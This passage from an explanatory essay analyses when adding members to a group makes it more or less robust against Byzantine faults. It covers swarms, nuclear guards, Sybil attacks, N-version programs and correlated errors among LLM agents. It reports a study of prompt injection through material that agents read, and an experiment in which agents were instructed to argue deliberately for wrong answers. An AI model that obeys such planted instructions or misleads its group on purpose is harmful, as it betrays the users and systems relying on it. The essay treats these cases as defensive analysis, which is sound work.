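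This newer work refines the error estimates but does not raise the breakdown point, which is still at most 1/(2 + B²) in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*.

Workers don't need identical data to avoid the lasting error but, as with 2f-redundancy, their data must lead to the same answer. If a single model suits all the honest workers perfectly, G is zero, and so is the error caused by differences in their data, as long as κB² is small enough. Ruan and colleagues mention that this can happen with models large enough to fit everyone's data.

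### What only one member knows

Some information has no duplicate. Suppose five robots on a straight road want to meet where the sum of the squares of their travel distances is smallest. Four report that they are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 kilometres, and the fifth reports that it is at 20. If all five are honest, the best meeting place is at 5.2 kilometres. If the fifth is lying, the best place for the other four is at 1.5 kilometres. The four can't tell which is the case, because only the fifth robot knows where it is.

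Gupta and Vaidya offer a weaker guarantee for such cases, provided that costs are never negative and liars are a minority. The server finds the group of n − f members whose best answer gives them the lowest total cost, and uses that answer. Here it chooses 1.5 kilometres. The total cost to all but at most f of the honest members is then no higher than the lowest possible total for all the honest members. The guarantee does not cover the remaining honest members, and if the fifth robot is honest, it has to travel 18.5 kilometres.

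*A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (Liu, 2021) describes a related limit that Su and Vaidya proved for cases where the answer is a single number. The group can always find an answer that is best for some weighted combination of the honest members' cost functions, but it can guarantee a meaningful weight for only h − f of the h honest members, where f is the number of liars. In a group of ten with three liars, that is four of the seven honest members.

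The more a member knows that nobody else knows, the less the others can do to correct its lies. They can either accept whatever it reports or ignore it and lose what it knows when it is honest. To be safe against f liars, the group must still be able to work out everything that affects the answer after losing any 2f members. If the group protects a fact by copying it, at least 2f + 1 members need a copy. If two other robots could see the fifth, its position would be protected against one liar. If one worker has the only examples of a rare disease, two others would need copies, which would take up their time and require the first worker to share its data.

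## When does adding members help the adversary?

Giving a fact to two more members protects it only if enough of them are honest. The limits in the earlier sections assume that at most f members are Byzantine, but enlarging a group also gives the adversary more members to corrupt. A larger group may therefore be safer or more dangerous than a smaller one, depending mainly on how likely each member is to be corrupt and how many corrupt members it takes to do harm.

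### The chance of exceeding the limit

Suppose each member is corrupt with the same probability p, independently of the others. (The next section drops the assumption of independence.) A group of n = 3f + 1 members loses its guarantee when more than f of them are corrupt, which happens with probability

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over k from f + 1 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. For example, take a group of four with p = 10%. The chance that nobody is corrupt is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, and the chance that exactly one member is corrupt is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or 29.2%. That leaves 5.2% for two or more. The table shows the risk for other sizes and probabilities.

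| Members | Corrupt members tolerated | p = 10% | p = 20% | p = 30% | p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 4 | 1 | 5.2% | 18.1% | 34.8% | 52.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 2.6% | 14.8% | 35.3% | 58.0% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.3% | 12.1% | 35.0% | 61.8% |
| 100 | 33 | below 0.001% | 0.07% | 22% | 91% |

At 10%, each step from one member to ten roughly halves the risk, and a group of 100 almost never exceeds its limit. At 40%, each step raises the risk, so a designer would do better to rely on one member than on 100.

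The turning point for large groups is p = 1/3, because a group tolerates a corrupt share of just under a third and the corrupt share of a large group is rarely far from p. The typical deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for p = 30% is about 14 percentage points in a group of ten, 5 in a group of 100 and 1.4 in a group of 1,000. The corrupt share of a big enough group will therefore almost certainly be below the limit if p is less than a third and above it if p is more.

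Small groups have a lower turning point because they tolerate a smaller share of corrupt members, such as 25% in a group of four. When p is above about 23%, a group of four is more likely to exceed that limit than a single member is to be corrupt. This is why, at p = 30%, the risk first rises with group size and falls only in much larger groups.

In a group that needs only an honest majority, adding members helps the adversary once p, each member's independent chance of being corrupt, exceeds one-half. At p = 40%, the chance that most members are corrupt falls from 40% with one member to 35% with three and 29% with seven. The same recruits would improve a majority vote counted by a trusted server but weaken a group that has to reach agreement by exchanging unsigned messages, because that group needs more than two-thirds of its members to be honest.

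### How many members it takes to act

A group needs a rule for turning its members' outputs into action, and with the wrong rule, every new member can help the attacker. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, studied a system that runs language-model agents on a user's computer and can carry out the commands they propose. The attacks used malicious instructions placed in material the agents read. The attacker succeeded in 24% of trials with one agent, and in 86% with seven agents and a rule that carried out an action if any one of them proposed it.

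The 86% reported for seven agents is close to what we would expect if the agents failed independently. If each agent resists 76% of attacks, all seven resist only 0.76⁷, or 15%, so at least one fails 85% of the time. For three and five agents, the same formula gives 56% and 75%, and Jamshidi and colleagues report 57% and 75%. They describe these as observed rates, with 800 trials per configuration, but they also say that the risk follows the formula and that their procedure runs each agent separately and then combines the results. The 86% may therefore be little more than the single-agent rate put through the formula, in which case it is poor evidence of how seven agents behave when they work together.

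Jamshidi and colleagues' results for a majority rule are harder to explain. If agents failed independently, the chance that most of them fail should drop from 24% with one agent to 15% with three, 9% with five and 6% with seven. They report that it rises to 33%, 41% and 48%. Agents that fall for the same attacks would raise the seven-agent figure above 6%, but couldn't raise it to 48%. If seven agents each fail 24% of the time, an average of 1.68 fail per trial. If four or more failed in 48% of trials, the average would be at least 1.92.

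The agents in the majority test may have been more vulnerable than the single agent, since the same paper gives success rates of 31% to 37% against the three models it used. The paper's discussion of its limitations adds to the confusion by saying that the analysis considered only the any-one rule. Its figures support a preference for majority voting over the any-one rule, but they are too inconsistent to show how much protection a majority provides. (A later section covers Wang, Chen and Gong's test of group size.)

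The any-one rule and the majority rule are two settings of the same threshold. If a trusted controller acts only when at least q of n members approve, the adversary needs q corrupt members to force an action and n − q + 1 to block one. The table shows the chances of forcing and blocking an action with seven members, each independently corrupt with probability 24%.

| Approvals needed out of seven | Corrupt members needed to force an action | Chance of that many | Corrupt members needed to block an action | Chance of that many |
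|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 85% | 7 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 4 | 6% | 4 | 6% |
| 5 | 5 | 1% | 3 | 22% |
| 7 | 7 | 0.005% | 1 | 85% |

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates wrongful actions, but a group of seven usually contains a corrupt member, who can then block every action. The best threshold depends on which error does more harm. It should be high for installing software or moving money and low for an emergency stop. If any one member can trigger the stop, an adversary who wants to keep a dangerous machine running must silence all seven, but false alarms will be frequent.

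A group with different kinds of agents has the same problem. Under the any-one rule, the most vulnerable agent sets only the minimum for the system's exposure, although Jamshidi and colleagues write that it determines that exposure. If three agents independently fell for 37%, 35% and 31% of attacks, 72% of attacks would fool at least one of them.

### Robots that hold the others back

Extra members can also do harm in groups that never vote. Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested ten small robots travelling as a group towards an infrared beacon. A robot could not sense the beacon's direction, only whether the beacon's light reached it or another robot stood in the way. Robots in the light kept slightly farther from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference made the group drift towards the beacon. The method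 needed at least five working robots, so the group appeared to have five spares.

A robot that lost all power did little harm, since the others steered around it as they would any obstacle. A robot whose motors failed while its signals kept working did much more harm. The others still treated it as a member of the group and tried to stay close to it, so it acted as an anchor. The table shows how long the group took, on average over ten runs, to leave its failed robots behind.

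| Failure | Average time to break free |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors but live signals | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors but live signals | 1,279 seconds |

In the last case, the group reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs, and up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

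Bjerknes and Winfield then modelled larger groups. A larger group is wider, so it has farther to travel before it is clear of a failed robot, and it also moves more slowly. Its width grows with the square root of the number of robots and its speed falls by the same factor, so the time it needs to break free is proportional to the number of robots, at about 88 seconds per robot. A larger group also has more breakdowns per hour.

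A group of ten robots needs about 15 minutes to break free. If each robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, an average of 0.3 more robots fail in that time. A group of 40 needs almost an hour, during which between four and five more fail. The model assumes that a group can recover if at most 10% of its robots have failed. For a group of 40 that limit is four robots, so its reliability is only about 50%. By the same formulas, a group of 100 would lose about 26 robots during one escape.

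These figures for larger groups are extrapolations, since the experiments never used more than ten robots. Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge that the 10% limit may not hold at larger sizes. They also restrict their reliability model to tasks that need teamwork. If each robot could do the job alone, a broken one would usually reduce the group's output only by its own share. Still, the experiment shows that a member that keeps taking part while failing can do far more damage than one that drops out. A Byzantine robot could cause the same damage deliberately by standing still and signalling normally.

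In the model, raising the robots' average time before failure from eight hours to 24 increases the largest group with 90% reliability from 20 robots to 70. Bjerknes and Winfield also argue that large groups need something like an immune system, so that robots can detect others that have failed and stop responding to them. This is hard when a robot has only partly failed. But many faults develop gradually, and *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) found that dealing with them before they hindered the group worked at least as well as reacting afterwards in almost every case tested.

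### More guards, more insiders

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American experts called for more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. He drew an analogy with aircraft engines, which Farnam Street quotes in *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. A second engine can keep a plane in the air if the first one stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. For illustration, Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures destroy all the other engines.

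Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that each engine independently fails on 10% of flights and that a plane can fly on one engine. Each engine then has a 4% chance of destroying the plane and a 6% chance of merely stopping. The plane crashes if any engine destroys it or if all of them stop, which has probability

1 − 0.96ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ.

This gives 10% for one engine, 8.2% for two, 11.5% for three and 15.1% for four. The second engine helps because it nearly removes the risk of having no working engine. A third barely reduces that risk further and adds its own fire risk. According to Sagan, Boeing used an analysis of this kind to choose two engines for its 777.

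One guard who secretly works for the attackers can endanger a whole facility, just as one engine fire can endanger a whole plane. If each guard independently has a 1% chance of being such an insider, the chance of having at least one rises from 5% with five guards to 18% with 20. *Insider threats biggest challenge to nuclear security*, from Stanford's research centre CISAC, reports Sagan's finding that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

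Sagan described two other ways extra protection can backfire. People may work less carefully when they expect colleagues to catch what they miss, and they may take greater risks because they feel protected. He gave the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger as an example of the second. Managers who had wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold changed their minds when an official reminded them that each joint had a backup seal, but the cold had made both seals less resilient.

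Bunn (2004) replies in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a larger force also limits what one insider can do. If one of five guards facing three attackers changes sides, the other four are in serious trouble, but one traitor among 20 guards makes little difference. A larger force can also use a two-person rule, under which nobody performs a critical task alone. Suppose 20 guards work in ten fixed pairs, and an attacker needs both members of one pair. If each guard has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, the risk is about 0.1%, compared with 18% if one corrupt guard were enough.

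Bunn also objects that Sagan's curves depend on assumed numbers. In Sagan's model of careless guards, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. If each additional guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, the force becomes much more effective than it ever does in Sagan's model, and never collapses. Bunn notes that no public data show which version is closer to the truth.

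He does add that pressure to hire quickly can weaken background checks, which would raise the probability that any given recruit is corrupt. The table at the start of the section does not include this effect, because it holds p constant as the group grows. If p stays at 10%, expanding from four members to seven lowers the group's risk from 5.2% to 2.6%. If careless recruitment raised p to just over 13% for every member, the expansion would not lower the risk.

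Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. Insiders caused security to fall as the force grew, and careless guards worsened the decline. Overconfidence did not cause a decline by itself, but it left the system more exposed to insiders. However, Ghaffarzadegan kept the capacity for supervising guards fixed as their number increased, so each guard became easier to corrupt. The result is a reason not to expand a force without expanding supervision, but it does not apply to every expansion.

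In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) rejects the comparison with engineering and considers redundancy "of little relevance" to nuclear security. His reason, according to Ghaffarzadegan, is that a guard, unlike a spare engine, can't necessarily do the whole job alone. On a panel transcribed by CISAC (2017), Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn had made both of them realise how little good empirical work on insiders existed. The arithmetic on both sides is sound, but nobody had measured the quantities needed to decide between them.

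### Members that the adversary invents

In an open network, an adversary may be able to add its own members instead of corrupting those the designer chose. Suppose 100 honest members run a procedure that tolerates fewer than a third corrupt. If an adversary registers 50 identities from one computer, the group has 150 members and can tolerate only 49 corrupt ones, so the guarantee fails even though the original members are all still honest. In general, the adversary needs half as many false identities as there are honest members, and if identities are free, recruiting more honest members doesn't stop it.

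Douceur (2002) named this attack in *The Sybil Attack* and analysed how far a group can prevent it by testing its members. A member who can't see the others directly can tell that two identities belong to different participants only by setting a task that one participant could not do alone. The member might ask every identity to solve a separate computational puzzle within a time limit, or to store a large amount of unique data.

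These tests limit the number of false identities only if every identity takes them at the same time. Otherwise, one computer can solve puzzles for any number of identities, one after another. Even simultaneous tests measure resources rather than the number of participants, so an adversary with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members.

Douceur concludes that if each faulty participant can present g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of corrupt identities tolerates only φ/g of corrupt participants. For a limit of one-third and ten identities each, that is about 3%. (The true figure is a little higher because the false identities also increase the total. One corrupt participant with ten identities among 20 honest ones controls exactly a third.)

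Having members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs q members to vouch for it, q corrupt identities can admit as many more as they like. Douceur claims in his abstract that without a central authority, these attacks are always possible except under "extreme and unrealistic assumptions" about equal resources and coordination.

That leaves a designer with two main options. One is admission control, in which a trusted authority gives each participant exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that this can eliminate the attack, but that the authority usually has to check people manually or in person, which is slow and expensive in a large system. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

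The other option is to base influence on a scarce resource instead of the number of identities. In a proof-of-work system, such as Bitcoin, participants compete to solve puzzles like Douceur's, and their influence is proportional to the computing power they use. In a proof-of-stake system, such as Ethereum, it is proportional to the money they deposit. An adversary with 1% of the computing power or deposits has 1% of the influence, however many identities it creates.

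The limit then applies to shares of computing power or money, which gives the fraction a definite meaning but lets some participants count for more than others. If 100,000 honest participants have deposited $100 million in total, a single adversary can reach a third of all deposits by adding $50 million. Security then depends on whether an attack would be worth that much to someone.

One operator can run many copies of an AI agent, so a group that gives each copy a vote gives that operator a vote for every copy it can afford to run. To tolerate a third of its operators turning hostile, the group has to count operators rather than copies.

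### Choosing a committee at random

Agreement among many thousands of members takes too many messages, so large systems often let a small, randomly chosen committee decide for everyone. Suppose 20% of a very large population is corrupt, and fewer than a third of a committee's members must be corrupt. The formula from the start of the section applies, with p as the corrupt share of the population, because the random draw makes each chosen member's chance of being corrupt almost independent of the others', even if the adversary selected its 20% carefully beforehand.

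| Committee size | Most corrupt members allowed | Risk if 20% of the population is corrupt | Risk if 30% is corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 12% | 35% |
| 100 | 33 | 0.07% (1 in about 1,400) | 22% |
| 1,000 | 333 | about 2 in 10²³ | 1% |

A committee of ten is too small for anything important. Whether 100 members are enough depends on how often the system draws a new committee. If it draws one every hour, it will get a bad one about every eight weeks on average. With about 230 members, the risk per draw falls below one in a million, so hourly draws would produce a bad committee less than once a century on average.

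The required committee size rises steeply as the corrupt share of the population approaches one third. When 30% of the population is corrupt, getting the risk of failure below one in a million takes more than 4,000 members, because a small imbalance in the random draw can push the committee's corrupt share past a third. When more than a third of the population is corrupt, enlarging the committee makes failure more likely.

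The safety of a randomly drawn committee hardly depends on the size of the population, as long as the population is much larger than the committee. If 20% are corrupt, a committee of 230 is about as safe for a million members as for a hundred million. But this holds only if the adversary can't influence the draw or corrupt members after it. An adversary who learns who is on a committee of 100 before it finishes its work needs to corrupt at most 34 of them, whatever the size of the population. Designers therefore try to keep the members secret until they vote, or replace the committee faster than an adversary can corrupt its members.

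## What is redundancy worth when members share the same weaknesses?

The randomly drawn committee of 230 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding its limit on corrupt members, but only because each member's chance of being corrupt was independent of the others'. If all 230 members run the same program, and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding a flaw that lets them control it, the committee's risk is at least 1%. Drawing 1,000 members instead of 230 would not bring that below 1%.

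Every threshold in the earlier sections is a number of members. An attacker's effort depends on how many separate steps it takes to corrupt them, such as finding a flaw, stealing a key or bribing a person. The number of steps equals the number of corrupted members only if each step corrupts a single member.

Members can fail together without an attack. For example, copies of one language model may all misread the same clause in a contract. They are still honest, so the agreement protocol works as designed and the group agrees on the wrong answer. An attack that uses one weakness to take control of many members is worse, because all of those members then count towards f.

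Most measurements concern honest mistakes, because researchers can give the members a test with known answers. Such a test doesn't measure how likely one attack is to corrupt every member.

### The effective number of agents

The correlation ρ measures how closely two members' errors go together. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two members always make the same error. Suppose n members estimate a quantity and the group takes the average. Each member's error has variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, divided by n²:

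σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

The average of m independent members would have variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This m is the effective number of agents. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ but never reaches it.

| Correlation (ρ) | 3 members | 10 members | 100 members | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
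| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) took the formula from survey sampling, where people from one neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. They caution that the formula assumes the same correlation between every pair.

The effective number measures how much information the group's average contains, not how many corrupted agents its voting rule can withstand, so it cannot replace n in a rule such as n ≥ 3f + 1. Ten agents with an effective number of 2.2 still cast ten votes, and an attacker who corrupts three of them separately controls three votes.

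### A floor under the failure rate

A common-mode failure is one cause that makes many members fail together. Suppose that with probability c it makes every member wrong, and that otherwise the members err independently and the majority is wrong with probability e. The group then fails with probability

c + (1 − c)e,

which is at least c however large the group is. For example, let each member be wrong 20% of the time in ordinary cases, and let c be 1%. The group's failure rate is 20.8% with one member, 11.3% with three, 2.9% with nine and 1.1% with 21. After that, extra members achieve almost nothing.

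A shared cause of error need not make every member wrong. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni (2026) calculated how often a majority vote of nine agents would be wrong if each agent normally errs 20% of the time, but misleading shared evidence raises this to 80% in one case out of ten. The majority would be wrong in 11.57% of cases, compared with 1.96% without the misleading evidence. The vote still helps, since a single agent would be wrong in 26% of cases.

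If the shared evidence raised the error rate only to 40%, a large enough majority would still be right. Aksu (2026) states in *Odds Law* that, in general, a shared cause sets a minimum error rate for voting, which adding members cannot reduce, exactly when it can make members less accurate than chance. The harm therefore depends on how often the cause occurs and how badly it misleads members, and a single correlation figure does not capture both.

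Shared causes of error also make agreement less reliable. In Krishnamaneni's model, 10% of unanimous votes are wrong when the shared evidence produces an 80% error rate, and 24% are wrong when it produces a 90% error rate. If a reliable checker can review only some cases, whether checking close votes beats checking at random also depends on this rate. In the 80% case, checking close votes cuts the group's error rate to 7.93%, against 9.06% for checking the same number of cases at random. In the 90% case, checking close votes gives 9.98%, against 9.41% at random, and the best policy, which starts with the unanimous votes, gives 6.73%. These figures come from an exact calculation on invented votes, so they show what can happen but not how often it does.

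The money spent on copies could also be spent on making better use of a single agent. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, compare many parallel attempts with one agent that thinks for longer on the same budget. In their worked example, parallel attempts can't push the error rate below ρ times that of one attempt. If one attempt fails 20% of the time and ρ is 0.7, the floor is 14%, so an agent that can reach 10% by thinking longer would be the better use of the budget.

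Sharing a weakness sometimes reduces harm. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) gives the example of two beliefs that are each wrong 20% of the time. If harm occurs only when both are wrong, making the errors fully shared rather than independent raises the probability of harm from 4% to 20%. If either error is enough to cause harm, the same change lowers it from 36% to 20%. Likewise, the seven agents under the any-one rule, each fooled by 24% of attacks, would let through 24% of attacks instead of 85% if their weaknesses were identical. Shared errors weaken redundancy because it relies on some members being right when others are wrong.

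### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers tested the assumption that members fail independently decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and a majority vote among the programs decides the output. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. If the programs failed independently, a vote among fairly reliable programs would almost never be wrong.

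Knight and Leveson (1986) reported a direct test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate program that had already been through several million tests.

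Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the inputs, more than one program failed. If the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson list, there would have been about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults came from the same gap in knowledge. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. Separating the programmers did not prevent shared faults, since all the ones Knight and Leveson examined first occurred at both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer's version also had several faults in common with other programs.

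Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected that the experiment had not tested the method properly. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes it as a development process with diversity requirements, communication rules and isolation between teams. He thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use. In his group's study at UCLA, only one pair among the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical.

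Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence, and said its 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ.

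A group led by David Eckhardt at NASA tested 20 programs in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, this study also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, although its programmers used a method close to the one at UCLA.

Knight and Leveson report that a single program failed on average on 700 inputs in a million, while a group of three that voted failed on 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one. Voting made failures about 17 times rarer, which is a large gain, but a designer who had assumed independence would have expected them to be several hundred times rarer.

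That gap matters most in systems that must almost never fail. American aviation rules are generally taken to allow a critical system, on average, no more than one failure in a billion hours of operation, which is over 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at that level of reliability.

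The 1986 result has limits. Students wrote the programs, which had at most about 1,000 lines each, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this one problem. But they compared the number of joint failures with the number expected under independence, which later work on language models often fails to do.

### Language models make the same mistakes

Begin and colleagues had copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, trade in a simulated prediction market. Each question offered one true answer and one common misconception. Agents bought shares in the answer they believed, and the price served as the group's estimate. The honest copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent ones.

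Adding more copies did not improve accuracy. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were right between 66.0% and 69.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. These differences are within the margin of error, so the experiment does not establish that adding copies reduced accuracy. The effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 at every market size, close to what the formula predicts.

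Across four families of small models, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 provide about as much redundancy as 2.2 independent agents. Mixing models therefore improved redundancy, but the group still lacked most of what ten independent agents would provide.

Part of the similarity came from preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the kind of answer that people or a scoring system prefer. Begin and colleagues compared two sizes of the Tulu 3 model before and after this training. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 67.9% to 78.1%, so avoiding this training to get more varied agents would have meant using less accurate ones.

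The test may exaggerate the problem, because it collects misconceptions that models are likely to have learned from human writing. The models were also small by current standards; the largest had 70 billion parameters. Begin and colleagues mention a broader survey by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covered more than 350 models and found that more capable models made more correlated errors.

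Newer models show a similar pattern on a different task. Beaumaster and Schrater asked three copies of a model to infer what a teammate wanted or knew. GPT-5.4-mini misjudged the teammate 32% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 11% of the time. The chance that all three copies were wrong fell much less, from 16% to 9%. If their errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. When one copy was wrong, the other two were also wrong about half the time for GPT-5.4-mini and about 80% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, so extra copies caught a smaller share of the better model's mistakes.

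*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from different suppliers on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, although each question had three wrong options. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

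Majority voting seems to help a user who does not know which model is best, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not help. In their results, the majority vote scored almost ten points above the 15 models' average of 74.6% and beat 11 of them. A user who knows which model is best should use that model instead. Shared errors may also have causes outside the models. Some of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models had not been given, and one had a mistake in its answer options.

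The largest of these studies, *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026), covers decisions to approve or reject. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They estimated the correlation between the hidden scores assumed to produce the votes, so their figures aren't comparable with Begin and colleagues' figure. The correlation was typically close to 1 for repeated runs of one model and about 0.6 for models from different families. Taking the majority vote of three runs of the same model brought almost no benefit.

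In their mathematical model, an agent that is right with probability p (above one-half) belongs to an unlimited committee whose majority errs with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each agent is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, even an unlimited committee is wrong about 14% of the time.

Li and Hai also asked how many approvals a committee should require when wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections do different amounts of harm. On their scale, a simple majority had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold according to the harm from each error, while treating the agents as independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for correlations between the agents reduced it further, to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from weighing the two errors differently, which a designer could do without measuring correlations. The evidence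 is limited to yes-or-no questions from four existing tests.

### When some of the copies lie

All of these agents were honest. Begin and colleagues also instructed some of their ten agents to work out the truth and then support the opposite answer. They compared the market with a debate in which the agents read each other's arguments before answering.

| Honest agents | Malicious agents | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
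|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better than the market while at least half of the agents were honest and worse when most were malicious. (A later section explains how arguments pass errors between agents.) In the market, each further move in the price costs more, which limits what liars can do. The market's flatter decline is still a modest achievement, because 59% is not much better than the 50% that guessing would give. The paper also reports 67.6% for a market with no malicious agents, so the table can't show how much the first malicious agent lowers accuracy.

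Shared misconceptions may have weakened the malicious agents too. A malicious copy that holds the same false belief as the honest ones argues against it, and so accidentally supports the true answer. The correlation between honest and malicious agents' errors was −0.33, which fits this explanation. A real attacker who knew the right answers would not make this mistake.

### Counting families instead of members

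The one-third theorem still holds when members share weaknesses, because it doesn't depend on how members became Byzantine. But if one flaw can make every agent built on a particular model Byzantine at once, and those agents hold a third or more of the votes, that flaw alone can defeat a design that tolerates only fewer than a third.

To survive the compromise of any one family, a group needs its largest family to have less than a third of the members, so it must have at least four families. To survive the compromise of any two, the two largest together must have less than a third, which requires at least seven families. If the families are equal in size, surviving F compromised families takes 3F + 1 families in total, the same formula as for individual generals.

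Suppose 84 agents use a design that tolerates 27 Byzantine members, and each family has an independent 5% chance of having an exploitable flaw. The table shows the effect of dividing the agents equally among more families.

| Families | Agents in each | Whole families the group can lose | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 42 | 0 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 28 | 0 | 14.3% |
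| 4 | 21 | 1 | 1.4% |
| 7 | 12 | 2 | 0.4% |

Two or three families are worse than one, because the attacker has more chances to find a flaw and any one flaw is still enough to defeat the group. Adding families only starts to help at four, when the group can survive a flaw in one of them. Three would be enough if a trusted server counted the votes and only needed an honest majority.

Agents that share a model form a family, but so do agents that share an operator, a cloud account, a software library or a source of documents. Each agent belongs to several families at once, and the largest family of every kind has to stay below the limit on corrupted members. If seven agents use different models but all run from one administrator's account, an attacker who steals the password can corrupt all seven.

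Honest mistakes may call for yet another way of grouping models. Manrique and colleagues found that models of similar ability tended to agree, regardless of who made them. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model. Li and Hai likewise found no clear effect of belonging to the same family after controlling for ability and type of task. Who supplies a model is therefore a poor guide to which models will make the same mistakes, although a flaw in one supplier's systems could still expose all its models at once.

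### A bridge and a blockchain

The Ronin bridge moved money between the Ethereum blockchain and a network built for the game *Axie Infinity*. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of the bridge's nine validators. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine. The Axie DAO, a separate organisation, ran a fifth and had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf during a busy period in late 2021. The arrangement ended after about a month, but nobody withdrew the permission, so a thief who broke into Sky Mavis's systems could still get all five signatures.

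In March 2022, attackers who had broken into Sky Mavis's systems used its four keys and the leftover permission to approve two withdrawals worth roughly $600 million, which nobody noticed for six days. The threshold worked as designed, since the withdrawals carried the required five of nine signatures. One intrusion was enough because five of the nine validators depended on the same company. Adding validators would have helped only if other organisations had controlled them.

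Honest members can also fail together, as some of Ethereum's did in May 2023. Ethereum's validators run software, called clients, from several independent teams. A block becomes final only when validators holding at least two-thirds of the deposited money vote for it. On 11 and 12 May, two widely used clients, Prysm and Teku, became overloaded while processing old votes. So many validators dropped out that the chain stopped finalising blocks for about 25 minutes on the first day and more than an hour on the second. Validators running other clients kept producing blocks, and the chain recovered without finalising conflicting records.

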